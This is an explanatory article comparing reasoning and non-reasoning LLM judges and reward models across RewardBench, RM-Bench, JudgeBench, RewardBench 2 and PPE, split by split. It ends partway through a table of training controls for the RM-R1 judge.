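# Reasoning judges on reward-model and judge benchmarks, category by category

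## What do these benchmarks measure, and how are they divided?

A judge is a language model that assesses answers written by other models. It reads a prompt and one or more answers, then either picks the best answer or gives an answer a score. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers use judges to rank models, to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and to provide the signal a model learns from in training. Reasoning judges write a long chain of working before giving a verdict, while other judges give one more or less immediately. The usual view is that reasoning helps greatly when the answers concern mathematics, code or logic, and hardly at all when they concern conversation or human taste. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what the benchmarks contain.

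Reward models are close relatives of judges. They come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. People compare pairs of answers, the developers train a copy of the language model to predict which answer people preferred, and an optimiser then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn high marks from the copy. In the common design, the scalar reward model, the copy writes no text. As Miao, Liang and Du describe in *AdaJudge* (2026), it reads prompt and answer as one sequence, condenses its internal state into one vector (usually the state at the last token, a token being a word or a piece of one), and maps that vector to a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

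P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give 50%. Generative reward models are a mixed type. They are trained on preference data but write their judgments as text, as judges do.

### One test item

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment with a cat in a sealed box. One answer correctly explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Another is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The correct answer is labelled "chosen" and the wrong one "rejected", but the model under test doesn't see the labels. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. The item counts as correct because the correct answer scored higher, even though the margin was small. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra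 clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is, scored 4.66, so the model fails on that pair. Under the formula, the correct answer's chance of being preferred is about 50.2% in the first pair and 45.5% in the second. The extra clause changed the score far more than the physics error did.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the label. Random guessing between two answers would average 50%.

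Judges that write text need one more precaution, because they see both answers in a single prompt and the order can sway them. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests every pair in both orders. It gives credit only if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that picked one of the two answers at random on each run would score 25% under this rule, so a score in the thirties or forties may reflect inconsistency as much as bad judgment.

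Given the cat pair, a standard judge picks an answer immediately or after a few sentences. A reasoning judge might first write out what superposition means, compare each answer with that definition, and reconsider before choosing. It does this either because its developers trained it to or because the user turned on its reasoning mode. Hybrid models, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, can run with this mode on or off.

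### What is in each suite

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first of these benchmarks. It has 2,985 pairs of answers in four splits, drawn largely from existing datasets. Chat (358 pairs) compares answers from strong models with answers from much weaker ones, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the small Alpaca 7B, or highly rated answers with poorly rated ones. Chat Hard (456) draws mostly on LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool judges, in which the rejected answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different request. Safety (740) has 490 prompts that should be refused and 250 that only sound dangerous and should be answered, so a judge that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. Reasoning (1,431) has 984 pairs of correct and buggy programs in six programming languages and 447 pairs of correct and incorrect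 solutions to mathematics problems. Code and mathematics contribute equally to the Reasoning score, so each mathematics pair counts more than twice as much as each code pair. A fifth part, Prior Sets, takes about 17,200 pairs from older preference data and has half weight in the overall score.

Liu and colleagues objected to pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, since a reward model can pick the right one by recognising the stronger model's style. Most answers in RM-Bench, right and wrong, therefore come from GPT-4o. For Chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's training, to insert errors into good answers to factual questions. Annotators then confirmed that the good answers were accurate and the bad ones were not. (Chat has 129 items in the paper's statistics table and 183 in its text.) For Math (529 items) and Code (228), they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly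 and kept one answer that passed a check and one that failed it. Safety (441) mixes 284 harmful prompts with 157 harmless ones that sound alarming. The harmful answers come from an uncensored Llama model.

Unlike the other benchmarks, RM-Bench presents every answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In the Chat category, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones average 423. The benchmark compares each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues report the results at three levels. On Easy the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork's reward model, among the best when they ran the test, scored 46.6% on Hard,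 below the 50% expected from random guessing.

JudgeBench is a small, difficult benchmark of 350 answer pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. To build it, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt hard questions with known answers several times each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Knowledge (154 pairs) uses college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, Reasoning (98) uses logic puzzles and similar problems, Math (56) uses competition problems, and Coding (42) uses programming contest problems. Coding is so small that a single pair changes a judge's accuracy in that category by 2.4 percentage points. The method also lowers the score of whichever model wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs it wrote itself. GPT-4o, however, did no better on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own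 (56.6%), which Tan and colleagues attribute to Claude's pairs being harder in general.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) revisits the original suite's themes with 1,865 new items, about 70% of them built on unpublished prompts from real users. Its six domains are Factuality (475 items), Precise Instruction Following (160, with demands such as answering without the letter u), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495, on whether an answer stays with the question) and Ties (102). In every domain but Ties, each item has one right answer among four, so guessing scores 25% on average, compared with 50% on a two-answer test. Ties covers questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score rewards a model for rating every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers wider than the spread among the right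 ones. Judges that write text could either choose among the four answers or rate each alone, and Malik and colleagues report the better result.

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. For the first, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took 16,038 pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The votes come from 6,120 people, and accuracy excludes ties. The second part has 2,555 prompts from five standard tests: MMLU-Pro for general knowledge, MATH for mathematics, GPQA for science, MBPP-Plus for code, and IFEval for instruction following. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers from one model and graded them with the test's own checker. Judges then see five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

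### Where the labels come from

The labels in a verifiable split come from checking correctness, for example against a known answer or a test suite. Preference splits are labeled by what people, or a model standing in for them, said they preferred. A fair number of splits fall somewhere between the two.

| Source of the label | Splits (items) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer, unit tests or checking program | RewardBench Reasoning (1,431); RM-Bench Math (529) and Code (228); JudgeBench Knowledge (154), Reasoning (98), Math (56) and Coding (42); RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following (160); PPE correctness: MMLU-Pro, MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus, IFEval (2,555 prompts) | Verifiable |
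| Right answers that the makers confirmed by hand | RewardBench 2 Math (183) and Ties (102) | Verifiable |
| Factual accuracy, according to annotators | RM-Bench Chat (129) | Verifiable, without an automatic check |
| Factual accuracy, according to two language models that agree | RewardBench 2 Factuality (475) | Between |
| Mostly rejected answers that miss the request by design | RewardBench Chat Hard (456); RewardBench 2 Focus (495) | Between |
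| A rule about which requests deserve a refusal | Safety in RewardBench (740), RM-Bench (441) and RewardBench 2 (450) | Between |
| Stronger model over weaker, or high rating over low | RewardBench Chat (358) | Preference |
| Votes of users | PPE human preference (16,038), including its math (2,564), instruction-following (4,583) and hard (5,195) prompts | Preference |

The names of the splits are a poor guide to what they measure. RewardBench Chat and RM-Bench Chat both use prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, but RewardBench Chat mostly tests whether a judge picks the better model's answer, while RM-Bench Chat mostly tests whether it picks the answer without a factual mistake. "Reasoning" means code and mathematics in RewardBench and logic puzzles in JudgeBench. Instruction following is checked by a program in IFEval and judged by human votes in the Arena data.

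Mathematics is the clearest example, because PPE tests it against both user votes and known answers. Frick and colleagues included a crude baseline that favours the longer answer regardless of content. It is right 57.5% of the time on the math prompts with user votes and 50% on MATH, which has known answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead does better on MATH, scoring 86% there and 71.8% on the votes with the same judging prompt. The comparison is loose because the problems differ in more than their labels, but readers of a "math" result still need to know which of the two sets it came from.

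Verifiable labels can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues found that automatic checkers had marked some correct answers wrong over trivial formatting, so they used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to find and drop the disputed cases. In RewardBench 2's Factuality domain, two language models had to agree on each label, and Malik and colleagues only spot-checked the results. If both models missed the same error, a judge that caught it would be marked wrong. In the Focus domain, they verified the method of producing off-topic answers but not each answer.

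### Measuring what reasoning adds

The accuracy gain is the reasoning judge's accuracy minus the standard judge's on the same split, in percentage points. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), for example, a Qwen3 judge averages 84.45 on a multilingual version of RewardBench with its thinking mode on and 75.57 with it off, a gain of 8.88 points.

A gain is the share of verdicts that reasoning corrects minus the share it makes wrong. A gain of zero on a split can therefore mean that reasoning changed no verdicts, or that it corrected as many as it made wrong. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), which also runs Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning, gives an example of each kind of change. Reasoning corrects the judge's verdict on a JudgeBench math item and makes a correct verdict wrong on a knowledge item.

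A gain is easier to attribute to reasoning when little else differs between the two judges. A hybrid comparison runs the same weights with reasoning mode on and off, so the gain comes from reasoning, at least for that model. However, the model with reasoning off may be a worse judge than one developed without reasoning in mind, in which case the comparison overstates the gain. A hybrid comparison also doesn't show whether training a judge to reason is worthwhile.

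Comparing two judges trained from the same base model on the same data, one that reasons before its verdict and one that gives it directly, helps isolate the effect of reasoning. Miao and colleagues did not study a reasoning judge, but their results show why the matching matters. They trained several scalar reward models from Qwen3-8B on the same 40,500 or so preference pairs, changing only the layers that turn the model's internal state into a score. RM-Bench accuracy went from 67.3% to 71.1%. If such a small change can shift accuracy by nearly four points, a four-point gap between judges with different base models and different data could have many causes. Even in a matched pair, some of the gain may be due to the different training objective and additional computation usually needed to teach a model to reason.

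Comparisons between unrelated models are the easiest to find but the hardest to interpret, because they can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of size, training data or general ability. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 75.4% and GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the same prompt, a gain of 18.9 points. The gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 11.1 points. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a reasoning model, so the choice of baseline alone changes the gain by nearly eight points. A developer can still use such a comparison to choose between two available judges.

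All three designs leave open how much the standard judge may write. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with a bare prompt that asks only for the preferred answer, and with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own solution and discuss both answers before it decides. Overall accuracy was 50.9% with the bare prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt. The Arena-Hard prompt raised accuracy on Math by nine points, but on Coding GPT-4o judged one fewer pair correctly. o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o would have been 24.6 points instead of 18.9 if GPT-4o had used the bare prompt, and the extra 5.7 points would have come from the prompt rather than from o1-preview's reasoning. Other aids can also narrow the gap. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that showing the non-thinking judge seven worked examples raised its accuracy by 4.5 points. That was less than half of what the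 thinking mode added, and it took 4.5 times as much computation as the thinking mode.

Changing the prompt can produce part of the usual pattern even without a reasoning model. Frick and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the Arena-Hard prompt and with one from AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard prompt did better by 23 points on MATH but by only 2 on the human votes. It also did better by only 2 points on MBPP-Plus and 1 on IFEval, although both have checkable answers. These results hint that the splits with verifiable answers may not be the same as the splits where reasoning helps. The evidence is weak because the two prompts may differ in more than the room they leave for working.

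## Where on RewardBench does reasoning help?

The most direct evidence comes from switching one model's reasoning on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* does this on RewardBench's four main splits with three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters). Both modes get the same prompt. The judge sees every pair of responses in both orders, and each verdict counts separately towards accuracy.

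| Split | 0.6B, off → on | 1.7B, off → on | 4B, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 63.97 → 83.03 (+19.06) | 86.45 → 93.02 (+6.57) | 95.11 → 96.09 (+0.98) |
| Chat Hard | 44.52 → 46.60 (+2.08) | 46.60 → 60.14 (+13.54) | 60.09 → 78.78 (+18.69) |
| Safety | 47.77 → 48.11 (+0.34) | 71.59 → 71.69 (+0.10) | 84.19 → 87.70 (+3.51) |
| Reasoning | 51.53 → 70.32 (+18.79) | 65.79 → 86.92 (+21.13) | 77.06 → 96.08 (+19.02) |

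The Reasoning split is the only one with a large gain at every model size. On Chat, the 4B model gained only 0.98 points, or about seven verdicts out of 716. Fewer than 5% of Chat verdicts changed with reasoning, which corrected 2.66% and made 1.82% wrong. But the 0.6B model gained 19 points on the same pairs. Without reasoning, it got more than a third of them wrong, so it had many errors to correct, while the 4B model had few.

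A high error rate doesn't guarantee that reasoning will help, though. The 1.7B model got 28% of its Safety verdicts wrong with or without reasoning. The 0.6B model stayed near or below chance on Safety and Chat Hard, and may be too weak for those splits in either mode.

Chat Hard doesn't fit the usual summary well, because at 4B it gains almost as much from reasoning as the Reasoning category does. In the paper's table, the largest gain is on Chat at 0.6B and on Reasoning at 1.7B and 4B. This contradicts, at every size, the paper's claim that Chat Hard "consistently shows the largest accuracy gap" between the two modes. The near-tie at 4B also disappears in the paper's multilingual test, which covers a fifth of the items in 23 languages. There the 4B model gained 20.32 points on Reasoning, 10.87 on Chat Hard and 4.43 on Safety, and lost 0.10 on Chat. Still, Chat Hard's gain of 11 to 19 points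 is large for a chat category.

### What Chat Hard and Reasoning contain

Chat Hard barely measures conversational taste. Only 37 of its 456 pairs compare a fairly well-rated answer with one rated slightly lower. The other 419 come from LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*.

LLMBar has 100 ordinary comparisons, which the researchers filtered and edited until one answer was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are designed to mislead the judge, and they make up 70% of Chat Hard. For the largest group, Neighbor (134 pairs), the researchers matched each prompt with a similar one from the same dataset. The preferred answer was a weak model's response to the original prompt, and the rejected answer was a reference answer to the similar one, usually from a stronger model or a person. If the prompt asked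 for a poem about autumn, the rejected answer might be a better poem about winter. In GPTInst (92), GPT-4 wrote the similar prompt and ChatGPT wrote the rejected answer to it. In GPTOut (47), GPT-4 wrote a rejected answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

They then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders, and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The remaining pairs were therefore ones that judges of that generation tend to get wrong. This helps explain how the two smaller Qwen3 models could score below 50% without reasoning.

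The labels are still fairly objective. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of them, while Zeng and colleagues cite human agreement of 66% and 63% on two earlier preference datasets. A careful reader can usually find the right answer by checking both responses against the request. Most of Chat Hard is therefore closer to a verifiable split than to a preference split, so a gain from reasoning there is less surprising than the name suggests.

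A few sentences of reasoning may not be enough to help. When Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 some general rules for judging and asked for an immediate verdict, it averaged 80.8% on the trap pairs. When they asked it to reason concisely first, with the same rules, it averaged 76.6%. GPT-4 in 2023 had not been trained to reason at length as Qwen3 was, so this result is compatible with Qwen3's.

The Reasoning split combines two different tasks, code and math. Lambert and colleagues note that the working and buggy programs in the code pairs often differ by only one or two tokens. Each math pair contains a reference solution to a problem from the MATH dataset and a wrong solution written by a version of GPT-4.

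*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gives only a combined score for mathematics and code, but a discrepancy between two of its tables allows separate estimates. Without the thinking mode, the main results give 77.06% on Reasoning, while a table of correct verdict counts implies 81.57%. The main results probably weight mathematics and code equally, as RewardBench does, while the second table counts every pair once, which favours code. If so, reasoning raised the 4B judge's accuracy from about 65% to 95% on mathematics and from about 89% to 97% on code. Some other difference between the tables could make these estimates wrong, but they fit what Frick and colleagues saw with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a prompt that asked for a worked solution helped far more on MATH than on code.

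### What changes when the answers swap places

The Qwen3 study also measured how often the 4B judge kept its verdict when the two answers were swapped, using a sample of 1,000 RewardBench items. On Chat, the judge kept its verdict 95.25% of the time with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the figure from 88.92% to 93.38% on Safety, from 72.81% to 80.04% on Chat Hard, and from 76.44% to 96.40% on the Reasoning split.

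When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so half of its verdicts on such pairs are errors. Without the thinking mode, 23.56% of verdicts on the Reasoning split changed with the order, which accounts for about 11.8 of the judge's 22.9 points of error. With the thinking mode, the same calculation gives 1.8 points of error. Roughly 10 of the 19 points gained on Reasoning therefore came from verdicts that stopped depending on order.

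Chat Hard looks different. Changed verdicts fell only from 27% to 20%, which explains less than 4 of the 18.7 points gained. Most of the improvement came from pairs that the judge had previously got wrong both ways round. (These are rough estimates, because the consistency figures come from a sample and the accuracy figures from the full splits.)

The difference makes sense given what the splits contain. Two programs that differ by one token look much the same to a judge that doesn't trace through them, so position can decide the verdict. In a typical LLMBar trap, the wrong answer looks better in either position.

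Padding is another irrelevant feature that can sway a judge. The researchers had a model lengthen the rejected answers in pairs with checkable labels, then measured consistency again. Thinking mode raised it from 59.45% to 71.89% on the Chat Hard split and from 88.28% to 95.06% on the Reasoning split. So thinking reduced the effect of length but didn't remove it, and more of the effect remained on Chat Hard, where the wrong answers were already attractive.

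### Rubrics, references and the safety exception

A non-reasoning judge might close the gap if it had better information. The Qwen3 study tried several kinds of help, with these results at 4B:

| 4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 |
| No reasoning, written rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 |
| No reasoning, reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 |
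| No reasoning, seven worked examples | 94.27 | 69.41 | 91.69 | 79.15 |
| No reasoning, several verdicts combined | 96.09 | 61.73 | 84.46 | 77.77 |
| Reasoning | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 |

Safety is the exception, because the rubric helped more than reasoning did. The judge reached 95.34% with the rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.70% with reasoning and no rubric. At 1.7B, the rubric raised accuracy to 84.46%, while reasoning left it at about 72%. The paper's explanation is that safety judgments depend on a policy, and a checklist supplies that policy more reliably than reasoning can rediscover it.

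That seems right, but the judge gets a lot of information from the rubrics. The researchers wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench. Under the rubric for dangerous requests, the correct behaviour is to refuse. In practice, someone would have to decide whether a request was dangerous before choosing that rubric, and that decision is much of what the Safety split is meant to test. The 95.34% is better read as evidence that the judge's remaining Safety errors came largely from not knowing the labelling rule.

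The seven worked examples are a fairer comparison, since they show how the benchmark labels pairs without attaching the rule to each one. They beat reasoning on Safety at all three sizes, by 4 to 10 points. The rubric was less consistent. At 0.6B, it lowered Safety accuracy from 47.77% to 43.99%. The study reports no judge with both a rubric and thinking mode, so it can't show whether combining them would work better than either alone.

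The Chat Hard rubrics are just as specific. The Neighbor rubric has the judge penalise an answer that solves a similar task instead of the stated one. Yet rubrics added only 8.77 points on Chat Hard, less than half the gain from reasoning, so a judge that is told what kind of mistake to look for can evidently still miss it.

Reference answers also fell short on the Reasoning split, where they added 8.59 points but left the judge more than 10 points behind its reasoning mode. A good reference answer gives the judge a solution to compare against, but some of Claude's may have been wrong, which would limit the gain. Combining several verdicts hardly helped on any split, so reasoning probably does more than average out random errors. Combining verdicts also took three times the baseline computation, while reasoning took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times.

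### Judges trained with and without reasoning

So far the baseline has been a hybrid model with its reasoning switched off. Two papers instead compare reasoning judges with judges trained to give verdicts directly.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train two judges, RRM-7B and RRM-32B, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each judge writes out its reasoning, then picks an answer, and receives +1 if the pick is right and −1 if it is wrong. The baseline, DirectJudge, is trained from the same base models on the same data but gives its verdict immediately. Those base models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which may put DirectJudge at some disadvantage.

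In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on two ordinary chat models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a reasoning judge, also called Think-J, and a direct judge on the same two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. Think-J first learns to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 difficult pairs and is then trained with reinforcement learning. They report the better of two reinforcement-learning variants for Think-J, which tilts the comparison slightly in its favour.

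| Matched pair, direct → reasoning | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 86.0 → 87.7 (+1.7) | 69.7 → 70.4 (+0.7) | 85.5 → 80.7 (−4.8) | 79.5 → 90.0 (+10.5) |
| RRM-32B | 96.1 → 94.7 (−1.4) | 85.1 → 81.1 (−4.0) | 89.5 → 90.7 (+1.2) | 90.9 → 98.3 (+7.4) |
| Think-J, Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | 89.8 → 94.4 (+4.6) | 74.3 → 70.2 (−4.1) | 82.5 → 83.8 (+1.3) | 61.3 → 79.8 (+18.5) |
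| Think-J, Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 95.0 → 96.1 (+1.1) | 75.9 → 78.6 (+2.7) | 87.2 → 85.9 (−1.3) | 75.8 → 80.4 (+4.6) |
| Think-J, Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 88.1 → 92.2 (+4.1) | 50.6 → 71.7 (+21.1) | 81.0 → 84.8 (+3.8) | 69.1 → 75.6 (+6.5) |
| Think-J, Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 88.0 → 93.9 (+5.9) | 41.1 → 74.3 (+33.2) | 41.5 → 90.3 (+48.8) | 47.8 → 77.8 (+30.0) |

Accuracy on the Reasoning split improves in all six comparisons, but two of the gains are misleading because training the baseline to give direct verdicts made it worse. On HelpSteer2, this training lowered Llama-3-8B from 63.4% to 47.8% on Reasoning and from 76.5% to 41.5% on Safety, so the very large gains in the last row mostly reflect the weakened baseline. On HH-RLHF, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's Reasoning accuracy from 77.3% to 61.3%, and Think-J's 79.8% is only 2.5 points above the untrained model. The other four comparisons show gains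 of 4.6 to 10.5 points, compared with about 19 to 21 for the Qwen3 models. Reasoning does help on this split, but the Qwen3 on/off comparison probably exaggerates how much.

The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker on Chat Hard. Reasoning made almost no difference to RRM-7B and lowered RRM-32B's score by four points, or about 18 of the 456 pairs. A majority vote over 16 reasoned verdicts brought RRM-32B only to 81.4%, below the 85.1% that DirectJudge reached with a single verdict. Reasoning helped in one of the two Qwen2.5-7B comparisons and hurt in the other, and only the Llama judges gained a lot.

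A likely reason is that training can provide some of the same benefits as reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9% on Chat Hard before training. After Huang and colleagues trained it to give direct verdicts, it scored 74.3% with one dataset and 75.9% with the other. That 17 to 19 point gain, made without reasoning, is about as large as the gain the 4B Qwen3 model got from its thinking mode. Llama-3-8B learned much less from direct training and finished at 50.6% and 41.1%, which left far more room for reasoning to help. On this reading, reasoning helps on Chat Hard mainly when the judge hasn't already learned to recognize the misleading answers. The evidence is thin, with four matched pairs from one paper and two from another, but this reading does explain results that otherwise look contradictory.

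Differences of three or four points on a single split should be read with caution, because a minor training choice can move a split by as much as some of the gains and losses in the table. When Huang and colleagues halved the weight of a formatting penalty in training their 32B judge, Reasoning fell from 92.0% to 87.4% and Chat Hard rose from 83.2% to 85.8%. Overall averages hide changes on individual splits. RRM-32B beats DirectJudge by 7.4 points on Reasoning but by only 0.8 overall, and *RM-R1* (2025) also reports its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning as averages for whole suites.

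Reasoning changes Chat and Safety scores little in most of the matched pairs, and the changes on Safety have no consistent direction. *Reward Reasoning Model* also tests its judges on PandaLM, a set of answer pairs with human preference labels. Reasoning raised agreement with those labels from 70.3% to 72.9% at 7B and from 76.7% to 78.8% at 32B. These gains are larger than those on Chat Hard at either size.

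Asking an untrained model to reason did not reproduce any of these gains. When Huang and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to think before its verdict, its accuracy changed by no more than 1.4 points on any split. The same request lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on all four splits, including a drop from 76.5% to 50.8% on Safety.

Scalar reward models complicate the Reasoning result. Huang and colleagues also trained these on the same data, and the one built from Llama-3-8B and HelpSteer2 scored 91.8% on Reasoning, 14 points above Think-J. With Qwen2.5-7B and the same dataset, the scalar model scored 61.4%, compared with Think-J's 80.4%. A scalar model can't write out a long calculation, so it is unclear how the Llama-based one scored so high.

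Models could plausibly be judging the mathematics pairs by style, because the right and wrong solutions come from different sources. In Lambert and colleagues' full results, the reward model beaver-7b-v1.0-reward chose the right solution in only 8.7% of these pairs, far below chance. It must have been responding to something that usually accompanies the wrong solutions. A model with the opposite preference would score very well without checking any mathematics.

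Results in *Reward Reasoning Model* support this suspicion. A 27B scalar model from Skywork scored 98.1% on RewardBench Reasoning, almost the same as RRM-32B's 98.3%. The paper also reports results on PPE's MATH pairs, which draw on the same family of problems but take both answers from one model, so a judge can't use authorship as a clue. On these pairs, another version of the Skywork model scored 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, while RRM-32B scored 94.3%.

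## What does RM-Bench show about judges trained to reason?

Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench's math and code problems from the same two sources as RewardBench's Reasoning split, but GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong solutions, so RM-Bench also removes the authorship clue. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar reward model, scores 99.1% on RewardBench Reasoning but only 65.6% on RM-Bench Math and 56.8% on RM-Bench Code. The top judge in *RM-R1* falls much less, from 96.8% to 91.8% on Math and 74.1% on Code. It reasons at length before its verdict, but it also has a different base model, training data and training method, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

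### How RM-R1 judges

Following its prompt, RM-R1 labels each item as Reasoning or Chat before judging it. Mathematics, code and anything that takes several steps of inference count as Reasoning, while open conversation, factual questions, rewriting and safety count as Chat. On a Reasoning item, the judge solves the problem itself and then checks both answers against its solution. On a Chat item, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria, justifies the weights and compares the answers on each criterion.

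The paper illustrates the Chat route with two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose the shorter list, marking the longer one down for symptoms it classed as untypical. An earlier version of the judge gave accuracy no weight and chose the longer list. But one of the symptoms RM-R1 marked down was vision loss, a recognised complication of the disease. A rubric can include a fact check without supplying the facts, so a judge that uses one may still miss the factual errors planted in RM-Bench Chat.

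In the first stage of training, distillation, the model imitates about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts. About a quarter were wrong, mostly on harder chat items, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those after being given the correct verdicts. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 more pairs. It uses the same reward as *Reward Reasoning Model*, which depends on whether the verdict is right and ignores the quality of the reasoning.

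### Two starting points, both with reasoning

RM-R1 has two 32B versions. The Instruct version starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and goes through both stages. The DeepSeek version starts from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from about 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples, so it skips the first stage.

| Benchmark and split | Instruct version | DeepSeek version | Difference |
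|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat | 75.3 | 74.2 | −1.1 |
| RM-Bench Math | 80.2 | 91.8 | +11.6 |
| RM-Bench Code | 66.8 | 74.1 | +7.3 |
| RM-Bench Safety | 93.9 | 95.4 | +1.5 |
| RM-Bench overall | 79.1 | 83.9 | +4.8 |
| RewardBench Chat | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 83.1 | 80.3 | −2.8 |
| RewardBench Safety | 91.9 | 91.1 | −0.8 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 95.2 | 96.8 | +1.6 |
| RewardBench overall | 91.4 | 90.9 | −0.5 |
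| RMB overall | 73.0 | 69.8 | −3.2 |

The RM-Bench rows show large gains on Math and Code and none on Chat, which looks like the usual summary. Because both judges write out long reasoning, the differences measure what one kind of reasoning training adds over another, not what reasoning adds over an immediate verdict.

Smaller versions follow the same pattern on Math and Chat. The DeepSeek version leads on Math by 15.1 points at 14B and 16.9 at 7B, and trails on Chat by 3.8 and 2.6. RM-Bench Chat is small, so none of these differences means much alone, but the DeepSeek version trails on Chat at all three sizes.

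The Instruct version does better on RMB, which has 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios. Some items compare two answers and others require picking the best of several. The biggest difference at 32B is on harmlessness items with several answers, where the Instruct version scores 68.2% and the DeepSeek version 61.8%. The source of the distilled reasoning may explain this. The RM-R1 researchers used Claude first partly because its reasoning addressed safety, whereas o3's tended to put helpfulness ahead of it. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the two versions are nearly tied at 81.2 and 81.5, which hides a trade-off between mathematics and harmlessness.

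### How much of the gain is preference training?

The paper also follows the Instruct version through its training on RewardBench:

| Stage, 32B | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
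| The same, with rubrics and task labels | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| RM-R1, with distillation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Overall, accuracy rose by 8.8 points on Chat Hard, 8.9 on Reasoning and 5.1 on Safety, and fell by 0.5 on Chat. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the plain prompt. Labelling the task added 2.1 points on Reasoning, where the label means the judge should solve the problem first. Distillation mainly recovered the three points of Chat accuracy lost during reinforcement learning. It lowered Reasoning by 1.1 points, although the paper describes it as helping on every split.

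These gains should not all be credited to reasoning. The original model had no training as a judge, whereas RM-R1 trained on about 72,000 labelled pairs and could learn from them which kinds of responses tend to be preferred. Such training alone improved Huang and colleagues' Qwen-based direct judges on Chat Hard. About two-thirds of RM-R1's pairs concern mathematics, code or other reasoning tasks, and that mix alone could produce larger gains on those tasks than on Chat.

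A better control trains the same model on the same data to give only the verdict:

| Training of the 32B instruct model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Reasoning and verdicts, same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdicts only, all data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Distilled reasoning first, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
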